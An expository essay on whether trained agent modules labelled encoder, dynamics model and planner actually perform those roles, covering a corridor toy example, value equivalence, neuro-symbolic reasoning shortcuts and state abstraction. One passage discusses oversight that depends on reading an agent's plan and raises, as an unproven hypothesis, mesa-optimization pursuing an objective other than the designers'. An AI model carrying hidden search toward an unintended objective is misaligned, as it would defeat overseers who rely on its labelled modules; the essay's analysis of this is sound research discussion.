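# Whether neural network modules named encoder, dynamics model and planner do what their names say

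## What a name on an architecture diagram claims

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Chess programs, robot arms and driving systems are examples. Many agents consist of neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training rather than from a programmer. Researchers usually draw such an agent as a diagram of modules, which are boxes with their own inputs, outputs and names, such as encoder, dynamics model, planner and policy. The arrows between the boxes show the interfaces, meaning the vectors (lists of numbers), images or text that one module passes to another.

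Names such as "encoder", "dynamics model" and "planner" describe the job each module is meant to do. A designer chooses them before training sets the modules' weights, and training usually rewards only the behaviour of the whole agent. The computation a name describes may therefore happen in a different module, take a different form, or not happen at all. Finding out whether a planner plans requires studying the trained network, with a fairly exact definition of "planner" in hand.

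### The standard boxes, in a corridor of five cells

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to show what each box receives and returns. The agent is in one cell and the goal is in another, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 possible situations. The agent has two actions, left and right, and each moves it one cell. If it walks into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives a reward of 0. The agent's observation is a picture of the corridor with itself and the goal marked.

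The *encoder* receives the observation and returns a latent state, an internal vector meant to summarise the agent's situation. In the corridor, a good summary needs only the agent's cell and the goal's cell. Real observations are larger. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber whose encoder compressed video frames of 64 × 64 pixels into vectors of 32 numbers. When one observation does not show everything that matters, as with a camera that sees half a room, the encoder must also draw on earlier observations and actions.

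The *dynamics model* takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Researchers call this module the predictor in joint-embedding systems, which learn by predicting the encoder's own vectors instead of pixels. If the agent is in cell 2, the goal is in cell 4 and the action is to move right, the output should describe an agent in cell 3 and a goal still in cell 4. Applying the dynamics model repeatedly to its own output gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted states. Errors compound over a rollout because each prediction starts from the one before it.

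Two further boxes score the predicted states. The *reward predictor* takes a latent state and returns the reward expected there. The *value predictor* estimates the value function, the expected future reward from a state under a given way of acting, usually with later rewards discounted. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 and the agent always walks towards the goal. Then a corridor situation has value 1 when the goal is one step away, 0.9 at two steps, 0.81 at three and 0.729 at four. A Q-value belongs to a state and an action together. With the agent in cell 2 and the goal in cell 4, going right has a Q-value of 0.9 and going left has 0.729, because the agent then has to walk back.

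A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it more generally as a mapping from the agent's task and its history of observations and actions to a distribution over actions. The definition doesn't specify how the mapping works. For the corridor, the policy could be a table with 20 entries or the rule "go right if the goal's number is higher than the agent's, otherwise left".

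The *planner* chooses actions by comparing the predicted consequences of alternatives. It receives the current latent state, runs the dynamics model forward under several action sequences, adds up the predicted rewards and values for each, and returns the first action of the best sequence. A planner also implements a policy, since it gives an action in every state, but it differs from other policies in how it arrives at that action. The planner and the 20-entry table take the same steps in all 20 situations, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the agent walk.

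Agents differ in which modules they have and when they use them. Some systems add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into a picture, partly as a training signal and partly so that people can look at the predicted futures. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, has no decoder and predicts only rewards, values and policies. Zidan and colleagues also contrast PlaNet and Dreamer, which both learn dynamics in a latent space. PlaNet searches through rollouts while it is acting, whereas Dreamer uses rollouts to train a policy, which then chooses actions without comparing rollouts. The term "world model" commonly covers the encoder, the dynamics model and the reward predictor, but Zhu finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" because researchers have applied it to dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators.

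Engineers commonly train these modules end to end, adjusting them all together to reduce a loss, a number that measures error, mainly in the system's final outputs. This does little to make any single module do the job its label names. Probes and ablations are two basic tools for finding out what a module does after training. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a named quantity, such as the agent's cell, from the network's internal vectors. In an ablation, researchers remove or disable part of the network to see what changes.

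### Four claims in one name

Someone who writes "dynamics model" on a box is usually claiming four things at once:

1. *Content*: the module's output holds the named quantity. The next state is there in the vector, for anyone with the means to read it.
2. *Function*: the module itself computes the named map. It works out the next state from the present one and the action.
3. *Use*: later modules rely on the output as that quantity. They treat the vector as a prediction of the next state when they score or choose actions.
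4. *Exclusivity*: no other module does the same work.

An encoder's vector can lack information that matters for the task. Zidan and colleagues report that Ha and Schmidhuber noted this risk in their own system, where a visual model that learns without reference to the task may reproduce unimportant fine detail and miss features that the agent needs.

A claim about a module's function is stronger than a claim about its content. An agent in a corridor might learn always to walk towards the goal, with a dynamics model that is accurate for steps towards the goal but returns nonsense for steps away from it. Anyone examining the agent in operation would find the correct next cell in the module's output every time. But the module does not compute the effect of an action in general, and a planner that used it to choose between left and right would be comparing an accurate prediction with noise.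 The claim about function is also false if the encoder has already worked out both possible next cells and the dynamics model only copies one of them, even though the output is then correct for all inputs.

A module can have the right content and still fail on use. For example, the corridor agent might have an encoder that returns the two cell numbers, a dynamics model that returns the correct next state for either action, and a last module, labeled "planner", that receives both predictions and the current latent state. Training might have left this module with a weight of zero on the predictions, so that it subtracts the agent's cell number from the goal's and chooses right if the result is positive. The agent would reach the goal by the shortest path in all 20 situations, and a probe would read the next cell from the dynamics model's output without error. But if a researcher ablated the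 dynamics model by replacing its output with zeros, the agent would move exactly as before.

The failure does no harm for this agent in this corridor, but it matters when somebody wants to change or check the agent. Suppose an engineer swaps the motors, so that the action "left" now moves the agent right, and then retrains only the dynamics model until its predictions are correct again. An agent that compared predicted outcomes would adapt immediately, but this one moves away from every goal until it hits a wall, because it doesn't use the correct predictions to choose its actions.

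Exclusivity is the easiest of the four to forget because it concerns the other modules in the diagram. The dynamics model may do everything its name implies while the policy network also makes its own forecast. In that case, an engineer who corrects an error in the dynamics model has not corrected it in the policy network.

How strictly to hold a designer to these claims depends on which quantity the name refers to. Zidan and colleagues say that a world model need only represent the aspects of experience that suffice for useful prediction and control, and they treat stable rollouts and useful planning as better marks of quality than faithful pictures. In a system like MuZero, "the next latent state" means the next vector in an abstract space learned in training. On that reading, the content claim is nearly empty, because whatever the module returns is the next latent state. The claim has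 substance only when someone takes the vector to represent something outside the network, such as where the agent will be standing.

### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this worry about earlier AI programs in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He criticized his colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL for pieces of a program. McDermott argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND begs the question, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. He suggested that the researcher instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. In a later appreciation of the essay, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the programmer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine says that such names record what the author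 would like the program to do rather than what it does.

McDermott admitted to the same mistakes and accused nobody of fraud. He closed by saying that most AI workers were "responsible people who are aware of the pitfalls of a difficult field". His argument is about the burden of proof, and it applies to modules with little change. If anything, the burden is now harder to meet. The programmer who wrote UNDERSTAND could reread his loop line by line, but the designer of a neural agent draws and names an empty box, which training then fills with millions of numbers that nobody wrote. Renaming the planner G0034 is still good discipline, but it now takes experiments to show that the module plans.

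Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the lure of what McDermott called wishful mnemonics among four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. Her examples include the words "learning" and "neural", IBM's statement that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages", and a DeepMind researcher's remark that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win". She argues that such language misleads the public and, even when experts mean it only as shorthand, can unconsciously shape how they think about their own systems.

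Mitchell extends the complaint from programs to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension or general language understanding. By 2021, machines had beaten the human scores on several of these benchmarks without having the general skills. Some had learned shortcuts, which are statistical regularities in the test material that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. The last module of the corridor agent above also uses a shortcut, but this one lies inside the agent, and a test of the agent's final answers will never reveal it.

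In a more recent critique, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that many AI terms have both a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one, and that speakers benefit from the everyday sense but fall back on the technical one when a critic objects. They count "planning / deliberation" among these terms. They also quote Rehak's observation that such words do no harm as long as specialists use them among themselves. This seems too generous for module names. Even the technical sense of "planner" implies a mechanism, in which the module compares the predicted consequences of alternatives, and a specialist can be wrong about that without thinking about human deliberation at all.

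### What rests on the names now

In some of the most ambitious current proposals, module names specify the design rather than just label its parts. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an architecture of separate modules with which machines could learn to reason and plan. In a talk from the same year, LeCun (2022) briefly described each module's job. Perception estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts future states, the cost module computes "discomfort", and the actor finds the best sequences of actions. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. In the vocabulary above, perception is the encoder, the world model is the dynamics model, and the actor is a planner or a policy, depending on how it works at the time.

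In what LeCun's proposal calls Mode 1, the policy module computes an action directly from the encoder's output, and the world model is optional. So even if every module did what its label says, the diagram alone would not show whether a particular action had passed through the world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the company's summary of the proposal, explains that each of the six modules is differentiable, meaning it can calculate how small changes in its input would alter an objective and pass that information back to the modules before it. This makes end-to-end training possible, so an objective applied to one module can change what another learns.

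Some hopes for AI safety also depend on modules doing what their names say. Zidan and colleagues list safety verification among the uses of a world model's predictions. They also count it as an advantage of such systems that researchers can inspect their rollouts, whereas the knowledge in a bare policy is hidden in its parameters. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 on the prospect that robust and verifiable world models might make AI systems reason more reliably and be easier to interpret.

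Two arguments here need different claims to be true. The first is that an overseer who can read an agent's plan can stop a harmful action before it happens. This requires the plan to contain the actions the agent will take (content), the later modules to carry out that plan (use), and no other part of the network to choose actions (exclusivity). The second is that engineers who have checked a world model against reality can trust the agent to take the true consequences of its actions into account. This depends on function, including in situations the agent has rarely met, and on use. The corridor agent's world model would pass any check, but the result would have no bearing on what the agent does, because the forecasts go unread.

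Labelling one module the planner implies that the other modules do not plan. A commenter under the post *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, questioned this premise by asking whether the trainable modules in LeCun's proposal (critic, world model and actor) were open to mesa-optimization. In mesa-optimization, training produces a component inside a network that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, possibly not the one its designers trained for. If such a search arose in the critic, the module that evaluates states, the agent would be doing some of its planning in a module not labelled a planner. The commenter offered no evidence that this happens, and only experiments on trained agents can provide it.

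## Why end-to-end training leaves module roles undetermined

Many divisions of labour among an agent's modules produce the same final outputs. End-to-end training on those outputs gives every such division the same loss, so the loss does not favour the one shown in the diagram. How many divisions remain possible depends on what the loss measures, what the training data contain and how much each module can compute.

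### Changing the code at the interface

Take a system of two modules. The encoder e turns an observation x into a latent state e(x), and a second module g turns the latent state into an output, so the system computes g(e(x)). Now choose any invertible function T on latent states, meaning one whose effect another function, T⁻¹, undoes exactly. Replace the encoder with T∘e, which applies e and then T. Replace the second module with g∘T⁻¹, which applies T⁻¹ and then g. The new system computes

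g(T⁻¹(T(e(x)))) = g(e(x)).

Its output is the same as before for every observation, so any loss that depends only on the output is the same too.

Suppose the encoder in the five-cell corridor returns the agent's cell and the goal's cell, for example (2, 4). T might replace them with their sum and difference, (6, 2). The second module can recover the goal's cell as half of 6 + 2 and the agent's cell as half of 6 − 2, then do the same computation as before. But anyone who still reads the first number as the agent's cell will place the agent in cell 6, which does not exist.

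The argument assumes that the modules are flexible enough to absorb the transformation T and its inverse, as neural networks often are. If the encoder's last step multiplies by a matrix W and the next module's first step multiplies by a matrix V, then VW = (VM⁻¹)(MW) for every invertible matrix M, so infinitely many weight settings give the same overall function. Putting a dynamics model between the two modules doesn't remove this freedom. If the model computes f(z, a) from latent state z and action a, replacing it with T(f(T⁻¹(z), a)) produces the same states in the new code, through a rollout of any length.

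This kind of freedom does little to weaken the claim about content, because T loses no information and a sufficiently flexible probe can still read the agent's cell from the new vector. But the loss doesn't determine the coordinates, so an engineer can't assume that the second number in the vector is the goal's cell, or attach the encoder from one training run to the planner from another and expect the pair to work.

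### Moving work across the interface

An encoder may also discard information and do part of the next module's job. Let h be the rule that training rewards, which gives the right output for each observation x. For a given encoder e, some module g satisfies g(e(x)) = h(x) for every x exactly when e never assigns the same latent state to two observations that need different outputs. Any encoder that meets this condition allows perfect behaviour if g has the capacity to do the remaining work. These encoders range from one that copies the observation, leaving all the computation to g, to one that computes the final output, which g then copies.

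Here are three encoders for the corridor, each of which lets the agent take the shortest path in all 20 situations:

| Latent state | Possible values | Agent in cell 2, goal in cell 4 | Work left for the last module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's cell and goal's cell | 20 | (2, 4) | Compare the two cells, or compare predicted outcomes |
| Signed distance to the goal | 8 | +2 | Check the sign |
| Direction of the goal | 2 | right | Copy the input |

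The signed distance is the goal's cell minus the agent's cell, which ranges from −4 to 4 and is never zero. With the direction encoder, the module labelled "planner" returns its input unchanged, so it receives "right" and returns "right". The encoder has already made the decision, and its output no longer summarizes the agent's situation.

The choice of code matters when someone wants to reuse the encoder. Suppose an engineer wants the agent to stop one cell short of the goal. She can keep the encoder and write a new last module if the encoder uses either of the two larger codes, but not if it uses the direction code, because a goal one step to the right and a goal four steps to the right give the same latent state. The direction code would also limit a dynamics model, since knowing only that the goal is to the right does not determine the result of one more step.

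Adding targets to the loss narrows the choice of latent code. If the agent must also predict the value of its situation, two latent states are no longer enough. It needs at least eight, one for each signed distance to the goal, because the value depends on distance. If it must predict the Q-values of both actions, it needs 14, because a step away from the goal reduces the return less when a wall blocks it. Even then, the three situations with the agent in cell 2, 3 or 4 and the goal one cell to its right can share a latent state. Only a target that depends on absolute position, such as redrawing the picture of the corridor, requires a separate latent state for each of the 20 situations.

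### Models that are right only about value

The dynamics model has a similar freedom, and some researchers regard it as an advantage. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on predicting what planning needs. Their definition rests on the Bellman operator, a standard step for improving an estimate of value. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the operator returns a new number for each state s:

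Bπ[v](s) = the expected value of r(s, a) + γ·v(s′).

Here a is the action that π chooses, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the corridor. A model supplies the rewards and the probabilities of each next state, so each model has its own version of the operator. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if their operators give the same result for every policy and every function in those sets.

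The predicted next state enters this definition only through v(s′). A model can therefore predict the wrong state without penalty if that state has the same value as the true one. Suppose the only function in the set is the value of always walking towards the goal. The agent is in cell 2, the goal is in cell 4, and the agent steps right. The true next state has the agent in cell 3, one step from the goal, with value 1. A model might instead predict that the agent moves left to cell 1 and the goal jumps to cell 2. That state also has value 1, because the agent is still one step from the goal. If all of the model's errors preserve the value in this way, a planner that looks one step ahead and scores the result with this function will choose correctly every time.

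Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions to the sets that define value equivalence never enlarges the class of equivalent models. With enough of both, the class shrinks to the true model alone, provided that model is among the candidates. For S states and A actions with known rewards, they show that the class has dimension at most S(SA − mk), where m counts the independent policies and k the independent functions. An unrestricted model of an environment with 20 states and two actions has 760 free parameters. With two policies, the bound is 400 for ten functions and zero for 20 functions. Requiring correct values for only a few functions therefore leaves most of the model undetermined.

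The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which trains a model to give high probability to the transitions the agent has observed. Grimm and colleagues show that when capacity is limited, this method can fail to find an exactly value-equivalent model even when one exists. They tested both approaches by collecting transitions under random actions, learning a model each way, and running the policy derived from each model in the real environment. The value-equivalent models gave better policies in four-room navigation, ball-catching and pole-balancing tasks, and their advantage was especially clear when the models were most restricted. A designer with a small network therefore has a practical reason to accept a dynamics model that predicts the environment inaccurately. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero's success rests on the same principle.

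*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires the model to match the long-run result of repeated updates instead of a single update, so the model must give the correct value function for each policy in the set. This requirement is looser. Even when the set contains every possible policy, many models usually satisfy it, and an optimal policy for any of them is also optimal in the real environment. The model can assign arbitrary dynamics to any features of the state that never affect value, such as the background of an image.

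Suppose a lamp on the corridor wall switches on and off in a regular pattern. A model that predicts the lamp is always dark can still support optimal planning, but value equivalence guarantees this only for the reward that defined the value functions. If the agent is later rewarded only for arriving while the lamp is lit, the model's predictions about the lamp matter for the first time, and training has done nothing to make them correct. A reader who took "dynamics model" to mean a model of the corridor would expect more than value equivalence guarantees.

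### Fixing one side of the interface

The algebra at the start depends on a second module that can adapt to whatever code it receives. Neuro-symbolic systems are a good test of whether fixing that module in advance settles what its input means. In these systems, a neural network extracts named concepts from an input, and a fixed set of logical rules derives an answer from those concepts. The training data normally contain the right answers but not the right concepts.

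*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies *reasoning shortcuts*, which are ways of assigning concepts to inputs that fit the training answers as well as possible but do not match the true concepts. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a network must compute the XOR of two digits, each a handwritten 0 or 1 shown as an image. XOR is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every answer right, because flipping both digits never changes whether they differ.

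It is possible to count the shortcuts. Let β be the fixed logic, c the true combination of concepts and α(c) the combination that the network reports. The answers are all correct if β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of maps α that pass this test, minus one for the map that gets the concepts right. (This counts only deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always reports the same combination for the same true one.)

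Two bits have four combinations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from the true bits to the reported bits. For XOR, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, so a map can report each of them as either one and still give the correct answer. The same is true of (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both give 1. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 maps that always give correct answers, and 15 of them are shortcuts, meaning they misreport some of the bits, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. If the designer makes a single network read each image separately, the only remaining shortcut is the map that flips every bit.

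More realistic rules allow far more maps that give correct answers. Each group of M concept combinations that share an answer multiplies the number of such maps by M to the power M. A simplified driving task in the same work has three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), and the car may go in only one of the eight combinations. The other seven all mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps give perfect driving decisions, and all but one get some concepts wrong.

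One of these maps labels pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. Marconato and colleagues then imagine an engineer reusing the perception module in an autonomous ambulance, with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would also drive through pedestrians. The rules are correct in both vehicles, but nobody checked the labels that the perception module passes to them.

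The number of shortcuts depends on the logic, the training data, the loss and the architecture of the concept extractor, all of which a designer can change. Processing each image separately changes the architecture. Changing the logic can also help. Suppose the XOR system must also output whether both bits are 1. Flipping both bits now gives wrong answers for (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the network processes each image separately, this removes the last shortcut. If it processes both images together, three shortcuts remain, because it can still confuse (0, 1) with (1, 0).

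Training data affects whether a module's role is determined. Suppose a network learns to add handwritten digits from just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the images of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. More copies of these two examples would not rule out this misreading, but adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine 2, 3 and 4.

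Changes to the loss are less reliable. Requiring the system to reconstruct its input from the concepts rules out maps that merge different concepts, but it permits a map that only swaps their names. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports a three-bit XOR experiment in which the system learned to reconstruct its inputs but still had the wrong concepts. Direct supervision, which means labelling the correct concepts for some examples, is stronger. But in the worst case, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the rest wrong, so full protection may require labels for every combination.

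The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues includes a theorem that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, any system that fits the answers perfectly has the correct concepts. The theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It also requires a technical condition on how the logic handles uncertain concepts, so that hedging between combinations with different answers never improves the fit. Takemura and colleagues (2026) show in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that testing swaps of two concepts is not enough to rule out shortcuts, because a longer cycle of exchanges among several concepts may preserve the answers even when no such swap does.

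A count above zero shows only that shortcuts are possible, but Marconato and colleagues found them in experiments even with large, unbiased datasets. It is harder to say how often they occur in deployed systems. A network's confidence doesn't rule out a shortcut, since *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* finds that models that treat concepts as independent can be overconfident when a shortcut exists.

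### Separate boxes with mixed functions

The evidence so far concerns what could happen at an interface. Béna and Goodman (2025) trained small networks to see whether dividing a network into modules also divides the work, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They distinguish structural modularity, in which most connections lie within modules, from functional modularity, in which different modules do different jobs.

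The main experiment used two recurrent modules (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) of 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). The task seems ideal for specialisation, because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

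The researchers measured specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing*: they trained a probe to read each digit from one module's activity.
- *Ablation*: they trained a classifier on both modules together, then masked one module and measured the loss of accuracy on each digit.
- *Correlation*: they held one digit fixed, varied the other and measured how similar a module's activity remained.

In each case, a module's link to one digit was compared with its link to the other. A score of 1 meant the two modules had specialised completely on different digits, and 0 meant they hadn't specialised at all.

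Béna and Goodman then varied p, the fraction of possible links between the modules that were active, and converted it into Q, a common measure of structural modularity. For two equal modules, Q is (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)) and cannot exceed 0.5. Specialisation was still weak at Q above 0.4. At Q = 0.4, about 11% of the possible links are active, or roughly 69 of 625 in each direction. All three measures of specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum.

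An earlier version of the work, Béna and Goodman (2021), *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, gives more exact thresholds for modules of 100 neurons. Two of its three measures began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the links between modules were active, which is fewer than 100 of 10,000 in each direction. The third measure, based on which weights mattered most to recognising each digit, increased substantially below about 11%. With more links than that, each module could get information about the other's digit as well as its own, so the two tasks didn't have to be kept separate.

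These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that such a simple task may discourage specialisation. Still, *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar result in recurrent networks trained on a task with two independent memory channels. The neurons mixed the two functions unless training penalised the information that two groups of neurons shared.

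### Whether capacity and architecture favour the intended split

Even if many divisions of labour between modules are possible, a defender of the labels can reply that training does not pick among them at random. Modules have limited capacity, designers choose which inputs each one receives, and gradient descent (the method of small adjustments that trains most networks) finds some solutions more easily than others. If these factors favour the intended division, the alternatives may matter little in practice.

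Béna and Goodman provide the best support for this reply. Specialisation was stronger when each module received only its own digit, when the modules were small and when few links joined them. When both modules could see both digits, they specialised once neither was large enough to recognise both on its own. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output also helped, perhaps because it forced the modules to do work that the output layer might otherwise have done. Specialisation disappeared if the two digits were usually the same, since recognising one then usually revealed the other. The XOR count also supports the reply, because making one network read each image separately cut the number of shortcuts from 15 to one.

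But a constraint favours whichever division of labour satisfies it most easily, which may not be the one the designer intended. In the value-equivalence experiments, limited capacity was the reason to prefer a model that ignored parts of the world. In the corridor, the same problem arises at the encoder. Sending the agent's cell and the goal's cell takes more than four bits, sending the signed distance takes three, and sending the direction takes only one. A designer who narrows the interface to keep the modules separate will therefore push the agent towards the direction code, in which the encoder makes the decision and the planner copies it.

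Restricting the encoder works better here than restricting the interface. If the encoder can only compute weighted sums of the picture's pixels, it can return both cell numbers or the signed distance between them, but not the direction, which requires a threshold. The last module must then work out the direction, but it can do this by checking whether a number is positive, without comparing the predicted consequences of going left and going right.

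## State representations that already contain the policy

A state should describe the agent's situation, not what the agent will do. Two agents with different policies are in the same state if both are in cell 2 and the goal is in cell 4. The direction encoder clearly breaks this rule, because its output is the action with a different label. Other encoders break it less obviously, with a latent state that may describe the agent's surroundings in some detail but lack the information a planner needs to evaluate any action except the one the agent usually takes.

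A belief state gives the probability of each possible true situation, given everything the agent has observed and done. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that an exact belief state, together with the rules of the environment, is enough to predict future observations and to compute the best achievable value for any reward that depends on the true situation. But trained encoders usually serve one reward and a narrow range of behaviour, and decisions can enter their output through the losses, the training data or the agent's memory.

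### Losses, data and memory

Many agents have an actor, which gives the policy, and a critic, which predicts value. Often both read the output of one encoder. During training, each module's loss produces a gradient, a list of small corrections that pass back through the interface into the encoder's weights. The encoder therefore changes in whatever way helps the actor choose and the critic predict, and neither loss requires its output to describe the situation.

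In the corridor, the eight signed distances are enough to satisfy both losses. Four latent states, one for each number of steps to the goal, are enough for the value loss alone, because a goal three steps to the left is worth as much as one three steps to the right. A real encoder may well keep more information than the minimum, but neither loss penalises it for dropping the extra information.

The training data can have a similar effect on the dynamics model. Suppose the data come from an agent that always walks towards the goal. The corridor has 20 situations and two actions, but the data contain only 20 of the 40 possible pairs, because the agent's action is a function of the situation, a = π(s). A dynamics model f(z, a) can fit these data perfectly by ignoring the action input and returning the next cell on the way to the goal. It would also make no errors on new data from the same agent.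 But a planner that uses the model to compare "left" with "right" gets the same forecast for both, because the model's predictions already include the agent's policy.

Ignoring the action also changes what the latent state must hold. Suppose a demonstrator walks towards the goal when a lamp is lit and away from it when the lamp is dark. A model that uses the recorded action can predict the next cell without any information about the lamp. A model that ignores the action must encode whether the lamp is lit in its latent state, because only the lamp indicates which way the demonstrator will go. The lamp then looks like part of the environment's dynamics, although it affects only the demonstrator's decision.

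Kim describes the general problem that a model trained only on observed transitions can learn correlations between events without learning how the world would respond to other actions. Solving it requires varied actions or extra assumptions about causes. In the corridor, a few random steps would supply the 20 missing pairs. Exploration cannot cover every pair in a large environment, so a model's accuracy depends on which parts of the environment the data-collecting policy visited.

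A recurrent encoder carries information forward from earlier steps, including evidence of the policy that produced them. Suppose the data mix two walkers, one that heads for the goal and one that always goes left. Both can reach cell 2 with the goal in cell 4, the first from cell 1 and the second from cell 3. From cell 2, the first walker's expected discounted reward is 0.9 and the second's is zero. A value loss on these data is therefore lower if the recurrent state records which walker produced the history, even though the cell and the goal are the same in both cases.

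A planner could then go wrong in a way that is hard to trace. After a history that resembles the second walker's, it might imagine a step right and receive a low value for the result, because the value predictor expects the leftward walk to resume. This follows from what the loss rewards, and only experiments could show how often trained agents do it. (Recurrent agents may also store plans for their own future moves, which is a different matter.)

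### From full dynamics to the best action

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives a five-level scale for how much a state representation discards. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment in which the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. An abstraction is a function φ that maps each true state to an abstract one, merging all states that map to the same one. The levels differ in what two states must share before φ may merge them.

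Walsh, Li and Littman restate the five kinds and their properties in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a short paper on reusing abstractions across tasks. The table also gives the number of latent states each kind requires in the corridor.

| What merged states must share | Latent states in the corridor | Planning with the abstract model | Q-learning on abstract states |
|---|---|---|---|
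| Rewards and transitions for every action | 20 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values of every action under every policy | 20 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values of every action under optimal play | 14 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal action and its value | 8 | Optimal | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| The optimal action | 2 | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

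Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. On the fourth rung, it converges if the agent collects data in one fixed way.

The top rung is also called bisimulation, as the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes. It lets a planner predict the result of any action sequence in terms of abstract states. With the second rung, a planner can still evaluate any policy on the original reward, but it may be unable to predict where the agent will be. With the third, it can correctly calculate how much reward a mistake loses, provided the agent plays perfectly afterwards. With the fourth, it can find the best plan and its value, but its estimates for worse actions may be wrong.

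An abstraction that keeps only the optimal action for each state can make a planner fail even on the original task. Suppose an agent in a hall can enter one of two rooms and then press a button. The button gives a reward of 10 in the left room and 1 in the right room, and entering the left room carries a penalty of 1. Pressing the button is the best action in both rooms, so the abstraction may merge them. Both doors then lead to the same state in the model, so the planner chooses the right door to avoid the penalty and gets a total reward of 1 instead of 9. An abstraction that also keeps the value of the optimal action would separate the rooms, because pressing the button has a different value in each.

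In the corridor, a planner can still succeed with the direction code, because steps towards the goal sometimes earn a reward and steps away never do. Walsh and colleagues add that policy search, which adjusts a policy directly based on its results, may still be effective on the bottom rung.

A state representation that preserves less information can still be worth using because it can have fewer states. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world with a colour and a counter, each of which can take d values. The number of states in the full representation grows with d². It grows only with d if the representation preserves the optimal Q-values, and doesn't grow at all if it preserves only the optimal action and its value.

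### The wall that the best policy never touches

Signed distance is on the fourth rung, so a planner that uses it can find the shortest path from every cell. The signed distance is +2 when the agent is in cell 1, 2 or 3 and the goal is in cell 3, 4 or 5, respectively. A step right reduces the distance to 1 in all three cases. A step left increases it to 3 from cells 2 and 3, but from cell 1 the agent walks into the wall and the distance stays at 2. A dynamics model that receives only the signed distance and the action cannot predict both results of a step left correctly.

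The best policy never steps left when the goal is on the right, so the conflict never appears in that policy's data or in the agent's play. All three situations have the same value, 0.9, under that policy.

Now consider an agent that chooses its direction at each step by flipping a fair coin. With the goal two steps to the right, the value is about 0.65 from cell 1, 0.52 from cell 2 and 0.47 from cell 3. The value is higher nearer the wall because the wall limits how far the agent can stray. The encoder maps all three situations to the same latent state, so the value predictor gives them the same value and must be wrong in at least two. Training the value predictor further would not help, because its input no longer distinguishes the three situations.

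Longer rollouts make the fault more visible. Suppose the dynamics model has learned that each step left adds one to the distance. If the agent starts in cell 1 and the goal is in cell 3, the model predicts a distance of 5 after three steps left, which is impossible in a corridor of five cells. By this prediction, the agent would then need five steps right to reach the goal, so the whole sequence would be worth about 0.48. In reality the agent hasn't moved and needs only two steps right, so the sequence is worth about 0.66.

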